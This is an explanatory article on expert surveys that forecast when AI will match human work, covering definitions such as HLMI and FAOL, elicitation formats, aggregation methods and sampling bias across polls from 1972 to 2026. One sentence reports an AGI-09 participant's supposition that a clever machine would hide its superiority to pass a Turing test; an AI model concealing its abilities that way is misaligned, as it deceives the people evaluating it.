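# Expert Surveys on When AI Will Match Human Work: What They Measured and How Reliable They Are

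## What an AI timing survey asks

An AI timing survey asks people, usually researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), when machines will reach a stated level of ability. Most of the interest is in when machines will be able to do the work that people now do for a living. Researchers have put versions of that question to experts since 1972. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and practised forecasters, who responded between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

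The answers depend heavily on which event the question describes. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

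That gap of 69 years is odd. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the difference. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have put people in a different frame of mind. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the experts answered.

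### The events

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which its respondents placed around 2047, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL), which they placed later, is the point when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, AI Impacts instructs respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

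Other surveys use a share of work as the milestone. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that changes society profoundly by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. They left that term out of their questionnaire because it was too vague to put a date on. Respondents instead estimated when AI systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of "human tasks" at the level of a typical human. "Human tasks" meant all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. Matching a typical human is a lower bar than the AI Impacts standard of working "better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that drafts contracts as well as an average lawyer, but at ten times the price, would meet the Gruetzemacher standard but not the AI Impacts one.

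Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar of these terms, but its meaning is the least settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists several competing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another definition requires the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, and others require that a system pursue its own goals or do nearly all AI research. A system could meet one of these definitions without being close to meeting another, so two forecasts of "AGI" may be about different events.

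Even HLMI has had more than one meaning. In a poll that began in 2012, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the name for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much easier target than doing every task better and for less money. The definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was drafted by large language models and checked by human researchers, wrongly present Müller and Bostrom's wording as the one the 2023 respondents read. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were explicitly instructed to disregard.

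### One occupation, several dates

The answer to a survey question about AI timing can depend heavily on a word or two. Suppose a lawyer's job consists of ten tasks of equal size. In this invented timeline, machines can do five of the tasks by 2030, including searching for precedents and summarising documents, and nine by 2038. They can't do the tenth, questioning a hostile witness, until 2050, when they can do the whole job better and more cheaply than a lawyer. Courts and law firms take until 2065 to hand the work over.

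Suppose machines can do half of a job's tasks in 2030, 90% in 2038, and all of them in 2050, but don't actually do the job until 2065. A forecaster who foresaw this perfectly would answer with a different year depending on which of these milestones the question was about.

Percentages allow even more exceptions when they apply to a whole economy. Machines could do 90% of all human tasks while lawyers still did half of theirs, if machines could do nearly everything in enough other jobs. "Every" allows no exceptions, so a single task that machines can't do, in any job, delays the date. The FAOL respondents were reminded of this just before giving their date, when they had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

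For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, should it choose to. Under this definition, a task can be feasible before anyone has built a machine that does it.

Adoption, the actual use of AI for the work, also depends on prices, law, habit and politics, and can lag far behind feasibility. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. As a counterexample, they cite OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did, so the lag for electricity is a poor guide to the lag for AI. Still, adoption could trail feasibility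 by years, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

### How a belief becomes a curve

A single date doesn't show how certain someone is. A researcher who answers "2045" may be nearly certain of the mid-2040s, or may have picked the middle of a range that runs from next year into the next century. Surveys therefore ask for pairs of years and probabilities. The AI Impacts survey asks for three pairs for each milestone (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

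A respondent might think that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. On a graph of probability against years from today, these answers are three points on a cumulative probability curve, which starts at zero and shows the probability that HLMI has arrived by each year. If T is the number of years until HLMI arrives, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and the respondent has given F(5) = 0.10, F(20) = 0.50 and F(50) = 0.90.

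The curve's steepness shows how likely the respondent thinks HLMI is to arrive in a given year. If straight lines join the dots, the curve rises by 2 percentage points a year for the first 5 years, about 2.7 for the next 15, and about 1.3 for the 30 after that. The respondent therefore thinks HLMI is more likely to arrive in any given year between 5 and 20 years from now than in any year before or after that period. The remaining 10% covers arrival after year 50 and may include some probability that HLMI never arrives.

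A cumulative curve can flatten but cannot fall, because anything that has happened by year 20 has also happened by year 50. In 2023, about 200 respondents gave at least one set of answers in which the probability went down over time, and Grace and colleagues excluded those sets. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

Surveys gather the dots with either of two question formats. The imaginary respondent answered a fixed-probabilities question, which supplies the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks for the number of years. A fixed-years question supplies the years and asks for the probabilities. For HLMI, AI Impacts used 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most of its other milestones used 10, 20 and 50. The 40 was a slip in an early edition, and the team kept it so that later editions would match.)

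If the same respondent is asked the fixed-years question, their answers should fall on the same curve. At 20 years the answer is still 50%. Ten years is a third of the way from year 5 to year 20, so the answer is a third of the way from 10% to 50%, or about 23%. Forty years is two thirds of the way from year 20 to year 50, so the answer is two thirds of the way from 50% to 90%, or about 77%. A smooth curve through the same dots would change these figures by a few percentage points.

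| Years from now | Chance that HLMI has arrived | Format that asks for this point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | fixed-probabilities |
| 10 | 23% | fixed-years |
| 20 | 50% | both |
| 40 | 77% | fixed-years |
| 50 | 90% | fixed-probabilities |

AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the respondents to each format, and those who got the fixed-years questions gave systematically later forecasts. Someone with a settled curve in mind would have given the same curve in either format.

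### From many answers to one year

The simplest way to summarize the responses as a single year is to take the median, or middle, answer to one question, such as the year for a 50% chance. To produce an aggregate forecast, analysts fit a curve to each person's three points, combine the curves into one, and find the year at which the combined curve reaches 50%. AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging their heights at each year. Both 2047 and 2116 are aggregate forecasts produced this way.

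The two methods can give different dates. Suppose that three respondents put their 50% point at 10, 20 and 100 years, and that their curves are at 60%, 50% and 5% in year 20. The median answer is 20 years, but the average of the curves in that year is about 38%, so the aggregate forecast reaches 50% only after year 20. The median would be the same if the sceptic had given any other date after year 20, whereas the sceptic's low probabilities pull the average curve down at every date.

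Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several such summaries side by side. For a single, broadly capable system that could do 99% of human tasks, the median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, and the aggregate forecast (which combined the curves by a median instead of an average) was 56.46 years. The mean of the raw answers was 106.2 years because a few people gave very distant dates. For 90% of tasks done by a collection of narrow systems, the median answer and the aggregate forecast were nearly the same, at 25 and 24.76 years. The effect of the choice of summary therefore varies widely, and readers can't judge its size from the headline number alone.

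An aggregate curve also doesn't show whether experts are individually uncertain or disagree with each other. Suppose half of a group are certain that HLMI will arrive in exactly 10 years and the other half are certain that it will take exactly 60. Their average curve jumps to 50% at year 10, stays flat until year 60, then jumps to 100%. The average curve would be identical if everyone in the group thought the two dates were equally likely. Only the individual curves distinguish the two cases. Grace and colleagues plot a random sample of individual curves from their survey, and these are widely scattered. AI Impacts remarked on its blog that individuals "disagreed a lot".

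An aggregate curve is usually surrounded by a shaded band, which is a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view of the people it sampled. It does not show whether that view is right, and with enough respondents it becomes narrow even if they disagree widely. The HLMI band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this came from the larger sample (1,714 usable answers against 461), not from convergence of opinion. If the spread of views stays the same, that increase alone roughly halves the band's width.

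### Why ask experts, and how to check them

Another forecasting method is to extend a measured trend, such as the computing power used to train the largest AI models, which Sarma and colleagues estimate has multiplied by four to six each year since 2010. This method uses real data, but no one knows what amount of computing power, or what test score, corresponds to doing every job in the economy. Forecasters have to use their judgment to make that link, and they also have to assume the trend will continue.

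Another method is to build an explicit model. The "biological anchors" model estimates when there will be enough computing power to match a benchmark based on the human brain. Readers can inspect a model's assumptions, but changing them shifts the result a lot, and estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues list the median years from several published models. Biological anchors gave 2052, and a model of whole-brain emulation gave 2064. Others gave years after 2100, including one after 3000.

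Asking people who work on the technology looks less crude next to that spread. Respondents can weigh things that no one has measured, including obstacles that only show up in the laboratory. Researchers can also ask about events that have no trend line, such as the automation of every occupation. The answers show the range of opinion in a field, and repeating the same question shows how opinion changes. However, AI researchers have presumably seen the same trend lines as everyone else, so surveys are not independent of extrapolations, and agreement between the two adds less support than it seems to.

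The main objection to surveys is that knowing how AI works is a different skill from predicting when it will be able to do something. Grace and colleagues concede this about their own respondents and say the forecasts should be one piece of evidence among many. How much weight the forecasts deserve depends on three tests.

One way to test a survey's reliability is to ask the same question in different words. People with firm beliefs should give the same answer to both versions. Large differences, which researchers call framing effects, suggest that respondents are making up a number on the spot. In that case, even the average of thousands of answers to one version is hard to trust.

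The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If respondents and non-respondents hold different views about the future of AI, the result suffers from participation bias, which a larger sample with the same skew would not correct. The result may also depend on whom the survey counts as part of the field, since attendees of a small AGI conference may not think like researchers who publish at a large machine-learning conference.

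The last test is whether experts' past forecasts came true when they said they would. Stable answers from a perfectly representative sample could still be wrong. This test is not yet possible for AGI itself because, as Sarma and colleagues note, there are no resolved forecasts to score. But in 2023 AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks, from writing a good high-school history essay to assembling a LEGO set, and forecasts of that kind can be checked as their dates pass.

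## Small polls of selected groups

Before 2016, most researchers who wanted expert opinion on AI timing polled whoever they could easily reach: the people at a meeting, the members of a society, or the names on a list of highly cited authors. People still run polls this way because a few dozen answers are easy to collect and a small group will put up with follow-up questions. The results can fairly represent the people who answered, but it is a mistake to treat them as the view of the whole field.

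### Polls at meetings, 1972 to 2011

Donald Michie, who directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh University, ran the earliest known poll. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, traces it to a June 1972 meeting on Lake Como of ten men, including Michie. Michie gave everyone two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years. He later sent the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published their answers in 1973.

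Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint those answers as percentages: 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. The figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. As counts, they match the rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. This makes the median answer 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that 50 years is longer than the median in almost all later polls, although early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism. She also notes that the scale was coarse. There seem to have been only five options, so someone who expected 35 years had to pick 20 or 50.

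In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop where AI got its name. The organisers used wireless voting devices to ask the audience for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never", according to figures that Müller and Bostrom later obtained from the organisers.

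Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, got very different answers from 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for specialists in AGI. The median dates for AI passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as a human) were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

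*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the poll, says the results broadly agreed with those from Dartmouth. That agreement is hard to see, since only 23 of the 123 voters at Dartmouth expected the event within 50 years. Part of the gap may come from the wording. The Dartmouth question was stricter, because a machine can pass for human in conversation without having every aspect of human intelligence. The audiences also differed, in that most of the academics at Dartmouth did not work on AGI, whereas people who attend an AGI conference have usually decided that AGI is worth working on now. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes them as probably "highly selected for being optimistic".

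The 21 people polled didn't all answer the same question. Some asked which Turing test the researchers meant, and the researchers told them to assume an hour-long version, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one through tricks.

The reasons participants gave in the AGI-09 poll have more lasting value than its median estimates. Readers can judge arguments on their merits however few people made them, but a median of 21 answers is much weaker evidence. One participant thought Nobel-level science would come before the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to hide its superiority to pass as human. Another thought better language processing might be enough to pass the school exam without producing anything as intelligent as a child. Most participants doubted that an extra $100 billion a year in funding would help much, and several thought it would slow progress by turning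 researchers into fundraisers and administrators.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a similar poll, taken at a conference in Oxford in 2011. The 35 respondents gave median dates of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The announcement of the results rightly included the caveat that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

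### How the mix of groups sets the date

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012–13, combining four groups. They invited 549 people and received 170 responses. They used their own, easier definition of HLMI, which required a machine to do most professions as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, and the pooled medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

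| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
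| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. They also gave the earliest dates for a 50% and a 90% chance. The pooled 50% date is the same as theirs and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's.

A pooled median always lies between the medians of the groups in the pool, so without the AGI attendees the 50% date would have been between 2048 and 2050, and the 90% date between 2075 and 2093. The 10% date would hardly have changed, since the four groups' medians for it were within four years of each other.

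No weighting of the four groups is right, because together they don't make up any larger population. As a rough illustration, averaging the same four medians gives about 2045 if each group is weighted by its number of answers, and about 2048 if each is weighted by its number of invitations, which gives the Greek association nearly half the weight. Müller and Bostrom's summary, "around 2040-2050", is safer than the single year 2040 because it includes the medians of all four groups.

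For the 90% question, 28 respondents answered "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the median. Counting them as extremely late dates, as AI Impacts does, could only have moved the median later. Nearly 18% of respondents ticked the statement that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% answered "never" for a 50% chance. Some people apparently gave a date for HLMI even though they had said no method would help bring it about.

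Those who declined to answer may have held different views. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To learn what non-respondents believed, the two researchers pressed 28 of them from two of the groups to answer, and three did. One gave a 50% date 55 years later than their group's median. The other two, both from the group of most-cited authors, gave dates that averaged 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but three people are too few to settle the question.

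A high response rate doesn't make a pooled figure reliable when it comes from one enthusiastic group. Müller and Bostrom's overall response rate was 31%, compared with 21% for the first AI Impacts survey, which received 352 answers from 1,634 authors according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). But the AGI attendees had so much weight in Müller and Bostrom's pooled figure because 65% of them responded.

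### The same definition, two decades later

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that the AGI attendees had made the forecast date earlier. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to survey 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he surveyed 548 readers of a news article about a poker program that had beaten top human players. The median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 for the AI authors, 2065 for the roboticists and 2039 for the readers.

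Walsh's result supports his suspicion, but the AGI attendees can't account for the whole gap. Without them, the earlier poll's 50% date would be 2050 at the latest, still eleven years before the date given by Walsh's AI authors. Even the most-cited authors in the earlier poll said 2050, though there were only 29 of them.

Differences between the questionnaires may explain some of the remaining gap. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000. Walsh offered 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians by interpolating between the options. A median of 2061 therefore means only that the middle answer fell between 2050 and 2075, and the four-year difference between his two expert groups is too small for this method to resolve. He reports medians of 2109 and 2118 for a 90% chance. Both are beyond the last dated option, so they depend on what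 date he assigned to "after 2100", which he doesn't state.

Before asking about HLMI, Walsh also had respondents judge each of 70 occupations for its risk of automation over the next two decades. Müller and Bostrom's survey instead began with a list of promising research methods. Thinking about individual jobs first might make full automation seem more distant, as it may have done for the FAOL question.

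The comparison between experts and readers is cleaner, since everyone answered the same questionnaire in the same few weeks. The readers put HLMI more than 20 years earlier than either group of experts. However, they had just read about a victory for AI and had chosen to take a survey about automation, so they don't represent the general public. Walsh observes that the forecasts of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were closer to those of these readers than to those of his experts, at least for the 10% and 50% dates. This doesn't show that Müller and Bostrom's respondents lacked expertise, since two groups can give the same date for different reasons.

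Walsh also describes an earlier attempt to test Müller and Bostrom's result. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". These answers need not conflict with Müller and Bostrom's result, because superintelligence is a far higher bar than HLMI and "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500. Müller and Bostrom's respondents typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years, so many of them could also have chosen "more than 25 years".

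### The design in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who lead work on catastrophic risks, asked attendees when they expected AGI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers the 59 who agreed to have their answers published. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance had a median of 2030.

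The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy. They took the rest of the wording from the AI Impacts question on FAOL, whose date of 2116 is 83 years later than the summit's. One commenter on the post attributed the summit's much narrower spread of answers to the switch from all jobs to 90%, and another attributed it to the different people. Both changed at once, so the data can't separate their effects. The threshold probably matters to some degree, since several respondents said their dates would be earlier for purely cognitive work, and one put the difference at one to three years.

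The choice of respondents almost certainly affects the results as well. Another commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* argued that people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and so are less likely to become leaders in it. The survey data give this some support, since respondents who expected AGI later tended to see less existential risk, although the correlation was weak (−0.25).

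The narrow spread also doesn't mean that these people were sure of their dates. The organisers didn't ask how late AGI might come, and people who are each very uncertain can still agree closely on the middle year. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of rapid AI progress, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195.

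Pollsters have also questioned small, selected groups outside AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) worked with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, to survey 111 national security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Most of them expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years, according to an interview in IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. IST also reports that 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, so the result is weak evidence of what officials who haven't would expect.

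In order of date, the polls' 50% years (or, for Michie, the median answer) are 2022, 2040, 2050, 2040, 2061 and 2033. These figures don't form a meaningful trend because the event being forecast changed from adult human intelligence to the Turing test, then to most professions, then to 90% of roles. Only the second 2040 figure and the 2061 figure share a definition, and between those two polls, about four years apart, the date moved 21 years later. Walsh had expected recent advances in deep learning to lead to earlier dates. The change of respondents and questionnaire outweighed any effect those advances had on opinion.

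### Eight experts and ten superforecasters

A small poll can be more useful when researchers want to know why people disagree. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on past forecasting questions in any field.

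METR asked about acceleration instead of a date for AGI. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The poll defined progress in terms of "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. For example, doubling the computing power used to train a model and halving the amount its algorithms need for the same performance would increase effective compute fourfold.

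The experts gave a median of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. METR then asked both groups what their estimates would be if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this evidence would remove most of the disagreement. Strong results on an existing set of day-long research tasks would not have been very informative, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

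The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. They disagreed even when assuming a threefold acceleration. Their written explanations suggest that they were partly imagining different scenarios. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

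One expert's change of mind can move these medians, because each is the average of the middle two of eight answers. On several questions, those answers differed by orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the group doesn't represent AI experts in general. METR wants to find out why the experts disagree about extreme events before it surveys a larger, more representative group.

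## The repeated survey of conference authors

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues, rather than hand-picking experts. It has given nearly the same questionnaire to such authors in four rounds, or waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The invitation rule defines the population the answers should represent, and repeating the survey shows whether that population's forecasts are changing.

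### From a list of papers to a forecast

For the 2023 wave, the team took the previous year's papers from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), searched for the authors' email addresses, and wrote individually to about 20,000 people. In 2016 and 2022 it had used only NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences.

Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how the team tries to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction, which some of the questions cover, so people with strong opinions on those subjects had little reason to accept or decline because of them. The team also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders, and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The money should attract people with no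 special interest in the future of AI, and Grace and colleagues found that it raised participation.

Before launching the survey, the team had test respondents think aloud while they answered, to find where people misread questions. The survey randomly assigns each respondent either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format, which they keep throughout. At later stages, it randomly assigns them one of several blocks or versions of a question, so most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the survey short while covering many topics.

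The random assignment of questions also explains why 2,778 respondents produced only 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL in 2023. On average, 96% of those who saw a given question answered it, and even the most-skipped question had a 90% response rate, though some readers took the low counts to mean that people had skipped the questions. Because the assignment is random, those who got the FAOL question should hold much the same mix of views as the other respondents, so the smaller number only makes the estimate less precise.

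The table gives the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.

| Wave | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | the same six | 1,580 analysed, of 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

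The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, which summarised the results when they came out in September 2026. Respondents had answered in December 2024, so the newest wave was 21 months old when the public saw it. Portfolio gives the HLMI year from the 2022 wave as 2059 instead of 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the 2022 forecast was about 37 years, which gives 2059 when counted from the summer of 2022.

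The team cut the number of respondents from 2,052 to 1,580 by removing the 23% it had invited by mistake. This shows how hard it is to match names on papers to working email addresses. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is AI Impacts' own account of the 2024 wave. On its website, AI Impacts calls that wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 wave had more respondents.

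### What moved and what didn't

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years between the first two waves, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The date by which respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved less, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

The date for FAOL moved more erratically. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. The date for HLMI moved only 13 years earlier in 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the expected wait shrank by about 35% for both events, from 142 years to 93 for FAOL and from 37 years to 24 for HLMI. The 48-year shift therefore doesn't show that opinion about occupations changed more than opinion about tasks.

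By the same calculation, the wait for HLMI fell by about a sixth from 2016 to 2022, while the wait for FAOL rose by about a sixth. The two events are so similar that it is hard to think of any news about AI that should bring one closer and push the other away. Chance differences between the samples are a more likely explanation, because only a few hundred people answered each question in the first two waves.

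Respondents who got the FAOL question also estimated when four occupations could be automated. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Compared with 2016, the 2023 dates were later for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, and earlier only for AI researchers, the respondents' own occupation.

In 2023 each respondent also judged four of 39 more concrete, shorter-term milestones, which gave about 250 estimates per task. For all but six of the tasks, the group saw at least a 50% chance that AI could do them within ten years. The tasks that met this threshold included building a payment-processing website from scratch, folding laundry, writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a real one by a star such as Taylor Swift, and fine-tuning an open-source language model (training it further for a particular use) without human help. The group expected much longer waits for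 wiring a house and proving publishable theorems. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do publishable mathematics.

Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Since the surveys were more than a year apart, the expected wait shortened by a little over two years. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years for the average shift, but the usual formula gives about 0.35 from their standard deviation of 2.0 years over 32 tasks. The shift is still nearly three times the larger figure. Each person judged several tasks, though, so the 32 results aren't independent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater than either figure.

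Compared with 2016, however, most dates moved later. Of 18 tasks that respondents had also dated in 2016, 15 moved later and three moved earlier. The survey's design pushes these dates later by itself, because the team kept asking about every old task, including any that AI might already have mastered, while the earliest possible answer moved from 2016 to 2023. Suppose respondents in 2016 expected AI to master a task by 2021, and a laboratory achieved it in 2020. A respondent in 2023 who hasn't heard about that, or who doesn't think it counted, may answer 2025. The forecast has then moved four years later even though the task was achieved early. For tasks that nobody had yet achieved, a later date does mean that people had become more cautious. The count of 15 includes both kinds of task, so it isn't clear evidence that progress had disappointed the field.

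AI Impacts also estimates timing without asking for a date. It asks researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area has covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median result was 19 years. That is near the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, which gives some support to the earlier headline date.

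The support is limited because the calculation covers one area at a time, while HLMI requires machines to master all of them, so slow areas would delay it. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

### Opinion, sample or chance

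The 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the best-known result of the series. Researchers may have changed their minds, the 2023 survey may have reached different kinds of people, or the difference may be due to chance in who answered.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether chance could explain the difference between the two waves. The test compares the averages of two groups after discarding a share of the highest and lowest answers in each, so that a few very distant dates don't distort the result. For HLMI, p = 0.0001, which means that if the two waves had drawn on populations with identical views, a difference at least this large would have appeared about once in 10,000 repetitions. For FAOL, p = 0.0052, or about once in 190.

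Both tests used only the respondents who got the fixed-probabilities format, so they cover half of the data. The other half seems to have shifted toward earlier dates too. Respondents who get the fixed-years format always give later dates, yet in 2023 they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in 2023. It could more easily explain the next change, from 2047 to 2042, because that change was less than half as large and the 2024 sample was little more than half the size of the previous one.

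A statistically significant difference between the two groups of answers could come from researchers changing their minds or from a change in who was sampled. The most obvious change in the sample was the addition of four venues. To check its effect, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of respondents in 2023 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the new venues can't have caused much of the fall.

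That check doesn't cover changes in who publishes at NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each wave and doesn't follow individuals, so the 2023 wave drew on a different set of NeurIPS authors than the 2022 wave. In each of the first three waves, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with undergraduate degrees from North America. A rising share of authors from Asian universities, for example, would bring the headline date forward even if nobody changed their mind.

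Rough arithmetic shows how fast that share would have to rise. A straight line between the two dates from 2022 (10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060) gives a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047, and a realistic curve would give somewhat more. In 2023 the chance by 2047 was 50%, so we can assume that the average curve rose by at least 10 percentage points at that date. Even if researchers who trained in Asia put the chance by 2047 30 points higher than everyone else does, which is a generous assumption, their share of the sample would have to grow by 33 percentage points to lift the average by 10, far more than a field's makeup changes in fourteen months.

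The 2023 wave could still have attracted people with a keener interest in advanced AI, because the subject was getting so much news coverage. ChatGPT had come out between the two waves, and prominent researchers had signed open letters about the dangers of AI. But the answers about risk became slightly less gloomy, when they should have become gloomier if alarm had drawn people in. The mean probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. The median answers about how much HLMI would speed up technological progress didn't change either. Only the forecast dates changed much, which is what one would expect if similar people had seen a year of surprising progress and revised their forecasts.

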